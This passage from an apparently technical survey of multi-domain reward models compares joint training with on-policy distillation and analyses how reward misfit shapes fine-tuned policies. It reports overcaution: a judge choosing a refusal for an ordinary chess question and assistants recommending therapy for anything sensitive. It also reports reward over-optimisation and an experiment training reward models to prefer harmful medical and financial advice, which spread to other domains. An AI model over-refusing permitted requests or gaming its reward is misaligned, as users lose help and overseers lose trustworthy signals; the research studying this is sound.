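| Pooled, joint training | 63.9 | 68.8 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Pooled, distilled | 70.6 | 72.1 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

In every column, joint training improved on the starting model but fell short of the specialist. The shortfall was largest in mathematics, at almost 10 points for Qwen and about 5 for DeepSeek. The two models have the same number of parameters, so size alone does not determine the shortfall. The DeepSeek model had already learned to reason at length about mathematics, which may have reduced its shortfall.

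Some of the losses look larger than they are because of how the benchmarks are scored. On RewardBench 2, for example, the Qwen specialists averaged 73.76% and the joint model 61.61%. Each item on that benchmark has one good answer and three bad ones, and a model gets credit only if it rates the good answer above all three. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that got 90% of them right would score 73%, and one that got 85% right would score 61%. The 12-point gap may therefore reflect a loss of only about 5 points in pairwise accuracy.

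To see where the loss came from, the researchers added the domains one at a time to the DeepSeek model. On RewardBench, its mathematics accuracy was 96.42% after training on mathematics alone, 93.96% with code added and 92.62% with safety added as well, a total drop of 17 questions out of 447. Averaged over all four mathematics benchmarks, however, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.7% with code and then fell to 81.8% with safety. So adding code seems to have left mathematics unharmed or even improved it, while adding safety hurt it. Accuracy on code rose by 1.25 points when safety was added.

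These averages also show that interference cannot explain the whole gap. The run on mathematics alone reached 83.9%, while the mathematics specialist, which also saw no other domain, reached 86.9%. That 3-point difference must come from something else that differed between the runs, such as their length or settings, or from chance. Adding the other two domains lowered the average by a further 2.1 points, so more than half of the DeepSeek model's shortfall in mathematics was present without any pooling of domains.

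One published example shows what interference can look like. A user asks for the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess. One answer is a refusal that recommends sportsmanship, and the other gives brief strategic advice. The jointly trained judge cited the user's "negative intent" and chose the refusal. The distilled judge correctly interpreted the request as an ordinary chess question. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the mistake occurs.

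### Distilling three specialists into one model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In the older method, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. Because the student trains only on the teacher's text, it may do badly after making a mistake the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text and the teacher assess it word by word.

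*RM-OPD* applies the method to reward models. First, the researchers train the three specialists and freeze them. The student starts from the same base model that the specialists started from. For each prompt and pair of answers, it writes eight judgments. A fixed rule then sends these to the specialist for that domain, using the dataset's own label. The specialist writes nothing. It reads the student's judgment and, for each token (a word or part of a word), reports the probability that it would have written that token at that point. The training signal for token $j_t$ is

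$$a_t = \log q(j_t) - \log p(j_t),$$

where $q$ is the specialist's probability and $p$ the student's. Suppose the student calls a step in a proof "valid" with probability 0.6, where the specialist would have done so with probability 0.1. The signal is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and the word becomes less likely. If the specialist's probability had been 0.9, the signal would have been +0.41, a mild push the other way. The researchers limit the signal to between −10 and 10, so no single token can dominate. After each update, the student writes new judgments.

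Averaged over the student's own choices, and leaving that limit aside, the signal is the negative of a KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right]$$

Training therefore moves the student's probabilities towards those of the matching specialist in each domain (mathematics, code or safety). This stage needs no preference labels because the student learns about them only through the specialists. After training, the student judges responses in every domain without the specialists or a domain label.

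Joint training by GRPO gives the judge much less information than distillation, which provides a signal for every token. Under GRPO, a whole judgment, often thousands of tokens long, gets one reward that depends mainly on the verdict. A critique that reaches the right verdict by guessing gets the same credit as one that checks every step. If all eight verdicts on a pair are correct and properly formatted, their rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from them.

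The first of two additions to this basic method corrects for the length of the judgments. The batches contained equal numbers of prompts from each domain, but mathematics accounted for 63.28% of the tokens that the student wrote, code for 21.96% and safety for 14.76%. The researchers divide each domain's target share, here one third, by its actual share of the tokens and multiply its signals by the result. These shares would give weights of 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

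The other addition is written criteria for the specialists. The safety specialist, for example, gets a short guide that warns against both harmful help and needless refusal. The student has to match the specialist's probabilities without the guide, so it learns to judge as if it had the guide too.

### Why joint training fell short

The distilled models did about as well as the specialists. Over all 16 tests in the study, the Qwen specialists averaged 77.41%, the joint model 71.45% and the distilled model 75.41%. For DeepSeek, the distilled model averaged 76.06%, slightly more than the specialists (75.11%), and the joint model averaged 72.72%. On RewardBench 2, where the Qwen joint model had lost 12 points, the distilled model scored 69.05%, recovering about 60% of the loss.

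A single network with 7 billion parameters can therefore hold most of what three specialists of the same size have learned. If the same network falls well short of that level after joint training, a good part of the shortfall must come from how it was trained rather than from using one model. This is encouraging for developers, who can change the training without running several reward models.

The cause of joint training's lower score is less clear. Without the reweighting that corrects for length, the distilled DeepSeek model's average over the three domains drops from 79.5% to 77.6%, compared with 76.2% for joint training. So more than half of the advantage over joint training depended on the reweighting. The remaining advantage was almost entirely in mathematics, where the version without reweighting scored 86.1% against 81.8% for joint training. In code it did worse than joint training,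 at 70.4% against 71.8%. Reweighting is not specific to distillation, so a developer could try it in joint training before training specialists.

The written criteria added another 1.7 points. They also lengthened the average judgment from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, so the distilled model used more computation on each verdict. Neither the criteria nor the extra length has much to do with interference, and a joint model with the same criteria in its prompt might also have improved.

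Some of the tests are small, so chance also affects the results. JudgeBench has only 90 mathematics questions and 73 code questions. Removing the reweighting lowered code accuracy on JudgeBench by 9.6 points, or 7 questions, and this drop accounts for most of the measured effect of reweighting on code.

The table leaves out the largest safety test, which gave less favourable results. On 7,064 safety items from a benchmark called RMB, the Qwen model scored 78.4% before any training and the safety specialist 79.0%. Joint training lowered the score to 72.2%, and distillation recovered little of the loss, raising it to 73.9%. The order was different with the DeepSeek model, where the specialist scored 66.2%, the joint model 67.3% and the distilled model 72.2%.

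Distillation has its own drawbacks. All the specialists must be trained first and then run to assess the student's text. They must use the same token vocabulary as the student, and their token probabilities must be accessible, which rules out many commercial models. The student also learns the specialists' mistakes, and a prompt that belongs to two domains still goes to only one specialist.

The study covers three domains and one model size, so it cannot show whether joint training would hurt larger reward models as much. The experiments at Anthropic suggest it would hurt them less. Distillation also did not always beat joint training outside the three training domains. When the judges compared pairs of creative-writing answers, joint training scored 67.7% and distillation 65.0%. Distillation led by 5.3 points on a related test where the best answer had to beat every alternative.

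### Where pooling costs little or helps

A study from Meta found hardly any interference. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a picture matches its caption or shows something unsafe. They compared six single-task judges with one judge trained on all six tasks, again using GRPO. Scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights "yes" and "no" equally.

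| Task | Single-task judge | Joint judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 80.50 | 81.63 | +1.13 |
| Technical quality | 80.77 | 81.37 | +0.60 |
| Rationality | 82.71 | 81.58 | −1.13 |
| Match with text (SeeTRUE) | 83.41 | 83.67 | +0.26 |
| Match with text (ImageReward) | 65.07 | 64.97 | −0.10 |
| Safety | 86.92 | 85.22 | −1.70 |

The separate judges average 79.9 and the joint judge averages 79.7. Wu and colleagues describe the joint judge as the best overall, but it is fairer to call this a tie, which is still a good result for one model that replaces six. When they trained the judges by supervised learning instead, joint training raised the average from 78.2 to 79.9. Most of that gain came from the first three tasks, which involve related questions about the quality of generated images.

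Safety lost the most under GRPO and also lost slightly under supervised learning. Other experiments also found conflicts involving safety. At Anthropic, harmlessness conflicted with helpfulness, but adding summaries caused no conflict. In *RM-OPD*, performance on mathematics held steady when code was added to the training data and fell when safety was added. This is probably because safety penalizes features that other domains reward, such as a direct and complete answer. Mathematics and code both mostly reward careful checking. If so, the choice of domains matters more than their number, but there are too few experiments to establish this.

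Generative reward models learn by the same algorithms as policies, so experiments on policies offer some further guidance, although their results also disagree. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a policy trained on mathematics with one trained on several domains, using the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition and 64 attempts at each. The multi-domain policy did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. An average would have hidden most of these differences because the gains and losses partly cancel. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, by contrast, policies trained on a mixture of mathematics and chat did worse than the best specialists. Raising the share of mathematics to 90% did not close the gap with training on mathematics alone. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) likewise reports that a 4-billion-parameter policy trained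 on four domains together did worse than policies trained separately, by amounts that varied with the domain.

Pooling data from several domains can also improve a reward model in the one domain of interest. *VersaPRM* (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In one test, it compared a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on a random sample of the same size from many subjects. The mixed model did better overall and slightly better at mathematics, despite having seen fewer mathematics examples. Every subject in this dataset has much the same standard, whether each step is correct, so the case resembles combining mathematics and code more than combining helpfulness and harmlessness.

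Results from psychological counselling are consistent with this but weaker. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared reward models trained on different mixtures, including one with 10,000 counselling pairs and one with 5,000 counselling pairs and 5,000 general ones. The model trained on the even mixture had the best average score over a counselling test and RewardBench. That average favours a model trained on both kinds of data, so it doesn't show that the general pairs improved the model's judgment of counselling. The paper did find that counselling data helped with general chat, where the reward model came to prefer sincere answers to generic ones.

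Developers can also train a reward model on general data first and then on data from a single domain. When Cheng and colleagues trained specialists for their four sharply conflicting simulated domains directly from the language model LLaMA, average accuracy was 77.9%. Training them first on about 91,000 general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness raised it to 83.1%, with gains in all four domains, even though this data was unrelated to them. Adding two more general datasets to the first stage lowered the average slightly, to 82.2%.

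## How accuracy varies across domains and transfers to new ones

Many developers download a published reward model instead of training their own, so it matters how much such a model's accuracy varies across domains. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average score among the models listed in *RewardBench 2*. Given four answers, it picked the right one 97% of the time on safety prompts, 85% on factual questions, 78% in mathematics and 66% on instructions with a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, also in the top ten, scored 96% on safety but only 37% on precise instructions.

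These differences may partly reflect how hard the benchmark's pairs are and how reliable its labels are in each domain, as well as misfit. The same model can look strong in a domain on one benchmark and weak on another. The table gives results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from 2024, on RewardBench 2 and three other benchmarks: *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Chance accuracy is 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the others, which compare two answers at a time.

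| Benchmark | Chat or general help | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96.2 | 62.8 | – | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| RMB | 78.1 | – | – | 75.9 |
| RMGAP | 66.9 | 61.9 (with code) | – | 66.4 |

### Why one model's safety score ranges from 66% to 96%

RM-Bench tests safety with two kinds of answer pairs. For a dangerous request, one answer refuses and the other, written by a language model without safety training, gives harmful information. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, one answer helps and the other refuses. The answers in each pair differ so clearly that most reward models score above 85%.

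RMB requires finer judgments because it also includes pairs of harmless answers, one better than the other. For example, a bare refusal is a poor reply to someone who mentions self-harm. The labels come from GPT-4, which scored each answer out of five. When three people judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 on 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs and 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs. A reward model that always chose as these people did would score about 78% on harmlessness, and the 75.9% in the table is close to that. GPT-4o scored 81.4%, probably because it shares some of GPT-4's preferences. People agreed with the labels on 89.1% of the safety pairs in the original RewardBench, where one answer is a refusal and the other is harmful.

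RMGAP's safety prompts are all harmless, and Zhou and Li removed every refusal, which leaves a test of style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each making a different answer the best one. For the task of defining armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suits the short, formal answer, while a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers suits the long, casual one.

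This design makes RMGAP a good test of whether a reward model uses the prompt. In every pair, each answer is the better one for one prompt and the worse one for another, so a model that did not use the prompt would score exactly 50%. The best of 24 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 69.97% overall, with 73% in chat and in safety, 68% in writing and 66% in reasoning. Each prompt also comes in three wordings with the same meaning, and the model ranked the four answers identically for all three only 58% of the time. Even strong reward models seem to make limited use of the prompt.

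Reasoning is the lowest of these scores, but this does not show that the model judges mathematics badly, because Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct. They suggest that a proof or a program leaves less room for variation in style, so the differences are harder to see. Models that write out a judgment tended to score lower on writing than on reasoning. One with 7 billion parameters scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning. Writing answers are the longest, at 1,454 tokens on average, and their length may make these models less sensitive to the style the user wanted. The benchmark combines all genres of creative writing in one score, so a model that judged fiction well and poetry badly would appear average.

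### Hard pairs, noisy labels and misfit

Reward models' low scores in mathematics seem to have come mostly from a lack of skill. Liu and colleagues made pairs of answers to mathematics and code problems by having GPT-4o answer each problem several times, then keeping one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The two answers can look very similar, and telling them apart may require solving the problem. In 2024, the best reward models scored about 60% on the mathematics pairs.

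Results have improved a great deal since then. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists scores for RM-R1, a family of generative reward models. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 67.0% to 80.2% in mathematics and from 54.6% to 66.8% in code, but only from 92.6% to 93.9% in safety. BR-RM-Qwen-8B, another generative model, scored 94.1% in mathematics, 92.7% in safety, 77.0% in code and 76.4% in chat. This single model judges all four domains, yet it scores highest in mathematics, where earlier reward models were weak.

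RewardBench 2 gives further evidence that the underlying language model's skill matters. It trained reward models from several language models on two mixtures of preference data. In mathematics, the choice of language model mattered far more than the choice of data, and reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat some built on 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. A better mixture of domains, or a separate reward model for mathematics, would not help much if the underlying language model cannot follow the mathematics.

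Noisy labels probably lower scores in domains that depend on taste. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided the items of five benchmarks into those with a correct answer and those whose label records a preference. Its best model scored 78.7% on the first group and 72.6% on the second. Because people often disagree about preferences, some of that difference would remain even for a perfect judge.

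Accuracy far below 50% indicates a systematic error, since difficulty and random noise alone would only lower it to about 50%. RM-Bench presents every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right in only 28.4% of these comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it must have been rewarding elaborate answers where elaboration was irrelevant. This is much better evidence of misfit than a low average, though it does not show that pooling was the cause.

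### Helpfulness and harmlessness in RMB

Zhou and colleagues found that reward models that judged helpfulness well tended to rank lower on harmlessness. Among the top ten models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.57. Eurus-RM-7B, for instance, was right on 81.8% of the helpfulness pairs, the second-best result, but on only 69.3% of the harmlessness pairs. Zhou and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since the harmless answer is often a refusal, which doesn't help the user.

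Selecting only the top ten models may have produced much of this pattern. A model weak in one domain can reach the top ten only by being strong in the other, so a negative correlation can appear among the leaders even when the two domains don't conflict. Across all 19 models that Zhou and colleagues list, pairwise accuracy on helpfulness and on harmlessness correlates at about +0.7, so models that were better at one were generally better at the other.

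Later benchmarks show little evidence of a general trade-off. The top model on RewardBench 2 scored highest on precise instructions and staying on topic, and its safety score was within 0.2 points of the best among the listed models. But that safety test mostly measures whether an answer rightly complies or refuses, so it may miss conflicts that appear in RMB's finer comparisons.

On RMB itself, training can still improve one domain while harming another. *RM-OPD* reports that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B scored 82.0% on code, up from 77.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model it was built on, but 75.7% on safety, down from 78.4%. The distilled judge in the same study gained almost 8 points on code and also did worse on safety after training. These losses are more informative than the correlation among the leading models because they come from comparing models before and after training.

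### Training on one dataset and judging another

A benchmark may cover domains that the reward model saw in training. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on domains they had not seen. They used three datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences, trained a reward model on one dataset at a time, and tested it on all three of the same kind. Each domain was therefore a dataset that shared a broad goal with the others of its kind, and they did not test transfer from helpfulness to harmlessness.

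The study is mainly about whether a large reward model can learn from a small one's labels. It also includes 8-billion-parameter models trained on each dataset's own labels, and these give the cleanest measure of transfer. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of the Llama models on helpfulness. UltraFeedback is a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

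| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Each reward model is more accurate than the others on the dataset it was trained on, and loses accuracy elsewhere. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 is more than 11 points less accurate than the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. Across helpfulness and harmlessness preferences and two families of language model, models trained on a different dataset scored an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on the same dataset the test came from. The average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness.

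The harmlessness average is low partly because of a surprising result on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, where models trained on either of the other two datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself by 3 to 7 points. A specialized reward model is therefore not always the most accurate, even in its own domain. In this case, the other datasets may have had clearer labels.

Training on a small model's labels added only 1.15 points to the average loss. Le and colleagues reduced this to 0.23 points with ANCHOR, a method that adds a penalty to keep the network's internal activations close to their values before training. Most of the loss from changing datasets remained even with this penalty.

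It is hard to tell what caused that remaining loss, because the datasets differ in several ways. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens, while Anthropic Helpful's average 162. Anthropic Helpful's labels are simple choices, while HelpSteer3's are graded preferences. The datasets may also reflect different ideas of helpfulness, in which case a model can learn one idea perfectly and still do badly on a dataset that reflects another.

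Lower accuracy on a new dataset also makes a reward model worse at selecting the best answer. In a test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on a small model's labels had to pick the best of four answers. The one trained on UltraFeedback succeeded 53.6% of the time, while the one trained on HelpSteer3 succeeded 45.2% of the time.

### A harmful preference that spread

Harmful preferences can also transfer between domains. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in one domain and found that the preference spread to seven others. They started from two published models, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 medical or 1,000 financial pairs in which the answer labelled as better gave plausible but harmful advice.

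In one medical example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. The good answer advises seeing a doctor that day. The harmful answer says this is usually unnecessary unless the seizure recurs or lasts more than five minutes. Both answers sound calm and knowledgeable, and the researchers matched them for length and hedging so the model could not rely on such cues.

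The test consisted of 799 new pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. After fine-tuning on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven domains. The figure was 97% after fine-tuning on financial pairs. The effect varied by domain, with the medically trained model preferring the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs but 55% of pairs about relationships.

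Puri and Prakash fine-tuned a control model on 1,000 medical pairs to check whether any narrow training would have this effect. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the politer one was labelled as better. The control model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs. The content of the preferences was therefore the main cause of the effect, although even training on politeness did some damage.

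Both kinds of training made the network's internal representations of sound and harmful answers much more alike. The angle between them fell from 27.6 degrees to about 4, and in the control model the average score gap in favour of the sound answer fell from 37 to 3. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 3 still means a 95% probability of preferring the sound answer, so the control model usually still ranked it higher. In the models trained on harmful preferences, a further change of a few degrees was enough to reverse that ranking. Narrow training can weaken judgments in other domains without changing most of the rankings there.

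The problem would have been hard to see on an ordinary benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial training and 78.5% after the medical training, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model. Its safety score fell from 96.3% to 89.8% and 85.3%, respectively. Most of the safety test measures how well a model judges whether to comply with a request, which is a different skill from noticing bad advice in a confident answer.

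The spread was also weaker on less similar prompts. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do about boredom or which historical figures to invite to dinner, the medically trained model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs and the financially trained one in 37%. All the test domains in the main experiment involve people asking for advice, and the researchers generated their prompts in the same way. They did not test how the altered reward models would affect a policy trained with them.

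Le and colleagues changed the prompts, the writers and the labelling all at once, while Puri and Prakash changed the topic and kept the form of the pairs much the same, so these two studies are not enough to conclude that bad standards transfer better than good ones. A preference probably transfers when the feature it rewards is recognisable in the new domain, whether or not rewarding it there is desirable. Unwarranted reassurance looks similar in medical and financial advice, but what makes an answer helpful can vary from one dataset to the next.

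### When prompts leave a specialist's domain

A specialist reward model's accuracy in its own domain is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. *Themis* (2026), a study of reward models for code, gives an extreme example. Its tests of readability, maintainability and security include seven sets of pairs. A 72-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics scored lower on all seven than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general model one ninth its size. The two models differ in age and training data as well as breadth, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that size does not make up for lacking a domain's standard of quality.

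Broader training data reduces the risk. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, one of the two preference mixtures was better for safety and staying on topic, and the other was better for factuality. Combining them gave a higher average than either alone with every starting language model. Bad labels from one domain can still damage a reward model trained on pooled data. Separate models would keep that damage out of other domains, as long as each model judged only prompts from its own domain. Puri and Prakash trained on harmful preferences alone, so their results do not show how far the damage would spread if the mixture also included correct labels from other domains.

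A rough calculation shows how often a specialist can receive the wrong prompts before its advantage disappears. Take again the scores of Siththaranjan and colleagues' models on helpfulness: 72.6% for the helpfulness specialist, 68.2% for the pooled model and 49.5% for the harmlessness specialist. If a share $m$ of helpfulness prompts went to the harmlessness specialist by mistake, and those prompts were typical of the rest, the two specialists together would score

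$$72.6 - (72.6 - 49.5)\,m = 72.6 - 23.1\,m.$$

This equals the pooled model's accuracy at $m = 0.19$, so the specialists would do better only if fewer than about one in five helpfulness prompts went to the wrong specialist.

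## What a misfitting reward does to the fine-tuned model

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how much each wrongly ranked pair harms the fine-tuned model, because that depends on how fine-tuning turns scores into behaviour. A small error in the score gap between two answers can greatly change what the policy writes, while an error about answers the policy never writes does no harm.

### From score gaps to behaviour

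For a prompt $x$, let $J(\pi)$ be the fine-tuning objective: the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model. To find the best policy, multiply each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(reward/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

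Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over all answers. Substituting this formula into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call this reweighting exponential tilting and describe it as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

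For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Fine-tuning therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer over the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. In the earlier example, a pooled reward model that ignored the domain learned a gap of 0.20 in favour of the cautious answer on every prompt. Suppose the starting model writes the cautious and the direct answer equally often, and β is 0.1. The odds become $e^{2}$, or 7.4 to 1, so the fine-tuned model gives the cautious answer 88% of the time, even on ordinary prompts, where people prefer it only 20% of the time.

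With β at 1, the same gap would give the cautious answer 55% of the probability, which is the Bradley–Terry prediction. Correct gaps would then make the policy choose the cautious answer as often as labellers preferred it, 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 90% on red-team prompts. A smaller β exaggerates every preference. At 0.1, the correct gap of −1.39 would make the cautious answer about a million times less likely than the direct one, so the sign of a gap matters more than its size. At the same β, the gap of −0.08 from the mixture with 40% red-team prompts would lead the policy to answer red-team prompts directly 69% of the time, although labellers preferred caution on 90% of them.

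The effect also depends on the starting probability. If the starting model wrote the cautious answer only 5% of the time, the gap of 0.20 would raise that to 28%. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 1.38 in its favor can make a one-in-a-million answer as likely as all the others together, provided training ever samples it.

The formula gives the end point of training, but developers usually stop well before reaching it. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by no more than about 0.1 points. *Where and What to Reward?* used no KL penalty in its runs. When the penalty is this weak or absent, the length of training limits how far the policy moves, but gaps with the wrong sign still push it in the wrong direction.

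### Offsets, scales and normalisation

A constant offset between domains leaves the score gaps unchanged, so it has no effect on the best policy. A difference in scale does have an effect. If one domain's scores are $s$ times as large, then

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/s}\right)$$

and the policy behaves as if β in that domain were β/s. Doubling the gap of 0.20 would raise the share of cautious answers from 88% to 98%. Because labellers agree more in some domains than in others, a single β holds the policy back less where agreement is high.

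Mismatched reward scales are most obvious when developers combine different kinds of reward. In some runs, *Where and What to Reward?* scored mathematics with a verifier that gave 0 or 1 and chat with a reward model. It divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two closer in scale.

Developers who use the PPO algorithm often whiten the rewards, which means subtracting the mean of the whole batch and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps very large scores from destabilising training. But every domain gets the same divisor, so if the gaps between scores are twice as large in one domain as in another, they remain twice as large after whitening.

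Offsets can even cause trouble when the developer whitens scores across a batch. Suppose scores average 10 in half the batch and −3 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. The standard deviation of the whole batch is 6.6, so whitening shrinks every gap between scores to less than a sixth of its size. Adding the KL penalty after this step has the same effect as multiplying β by 6.6. PPO also trains a value function that predicts the expected score for each prompt. Once the value function has learned the offset, subtracting its prediction removes most of the offset but does not restore the gaps.

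GRPO normalises scores within each prompt's group of answers, which removes differences in offset and scale between domains but does not correct a wrong ranking. It also discards the size of the gaps between scores. If half the answers in a group are cautious and half are direct, the cautious ones get +1 and the direct ones −1, whether the original gap was 0.20 or 2.20. A weak, mistaken preference for caution on ordinary prompts therefore pushes the policy as hard as a strong, correct one on red-team prompts. β is also harder to interpret, because the unit of reward now varies from prompt to prompt.

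Equalising the rewards does not equalise the domains' influence on the policy. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, the gradients from mathematics and chat still differed in size after GRPO's normalisation. One comparison run added a further normalisation for each task, which raised a Qwen model's average score slightly, from 40.4 to 41.9.

The scale of the rewards can also be too small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, the objective is almost flat and training is slow, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. How much the scores vary also depends on the policy, so one language model can train quickly and another slowly with the same reward model. The same could happen between domains if scores were widely spread for chat answers but close together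 for code answers. GRPO would enlarge the small differences between code scores, along with any noise in them.

### Why over-optimisation starts at different times

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Checking this with people at every stage would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. The gold model labelled the training data for a second reward model, the proxy, and its scores then showed the effect of optimising the proxy. The gold score at first grew with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell as the divergence increased further.

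Aouad and colleagues worked out how that point depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best possible improvement in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score did grow roughly as the square root of $\ln M$. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. They reweighted or selected sampled answers and did not train policies.

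If comparisons from one domain did not improve the reward model in another, a domain with less data would reach its limit earlier. This effect would be small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 lowers $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 6.9 and the attainable improvement by about 13%, so unequal amounts of data are unlikely to explain large differences between domains.

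Where the errors fall probably matters more. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) modelled the effect of rewards that reverse the order of either the best answers or the worst ones. Reversing the order of the best answers can look harmless at a small KL divergence, but the policy's win rate collapses as the divergence grows, because the exponential in the solution shifts more and more probability to the highest-scoring answers.

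A numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that reward errors of the same size can have different effects. Two proxy rewards each overrate some answer by up to 0.9. The first overrates poor answers that the starting model rarely writes. As optimisation gets stronger, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before dropping to 0.40. The drop comes late because the poor answers take time to become common. The second overrates an answer that is already common, and quality falls from the beginning, so a domain with this kind of error would have no good stopping point.

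*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that the timing differed in practice between medicine and science. It trained separate policies on questions from each field, with rewards based on written lists of criteria, and tested them on other benchmarks from the same fields. In medicine, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward's estimate kept rising to 72%. The science run fell much more steeply, losing 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The developer could have stopped each policy at its own peak, but a single policy trained on both fields would have only one stopping point.

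*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz) studies a related problem, in which several reward models score the same answer. Each reward stops being useful beyond its own threshold, and the thresholds shift when the rewards are correlated. The paper proposes adjusting the weight of each reward during training so that none passes its threshold.

### The assistants that recommended therapy

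Fine-tuned policies at Anthropic showed the effect of optimising too much for one domain and too little for another. Early in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of these policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, for instance, the policy recommended therapy or other professional help. These replies made the assistants much less useful.

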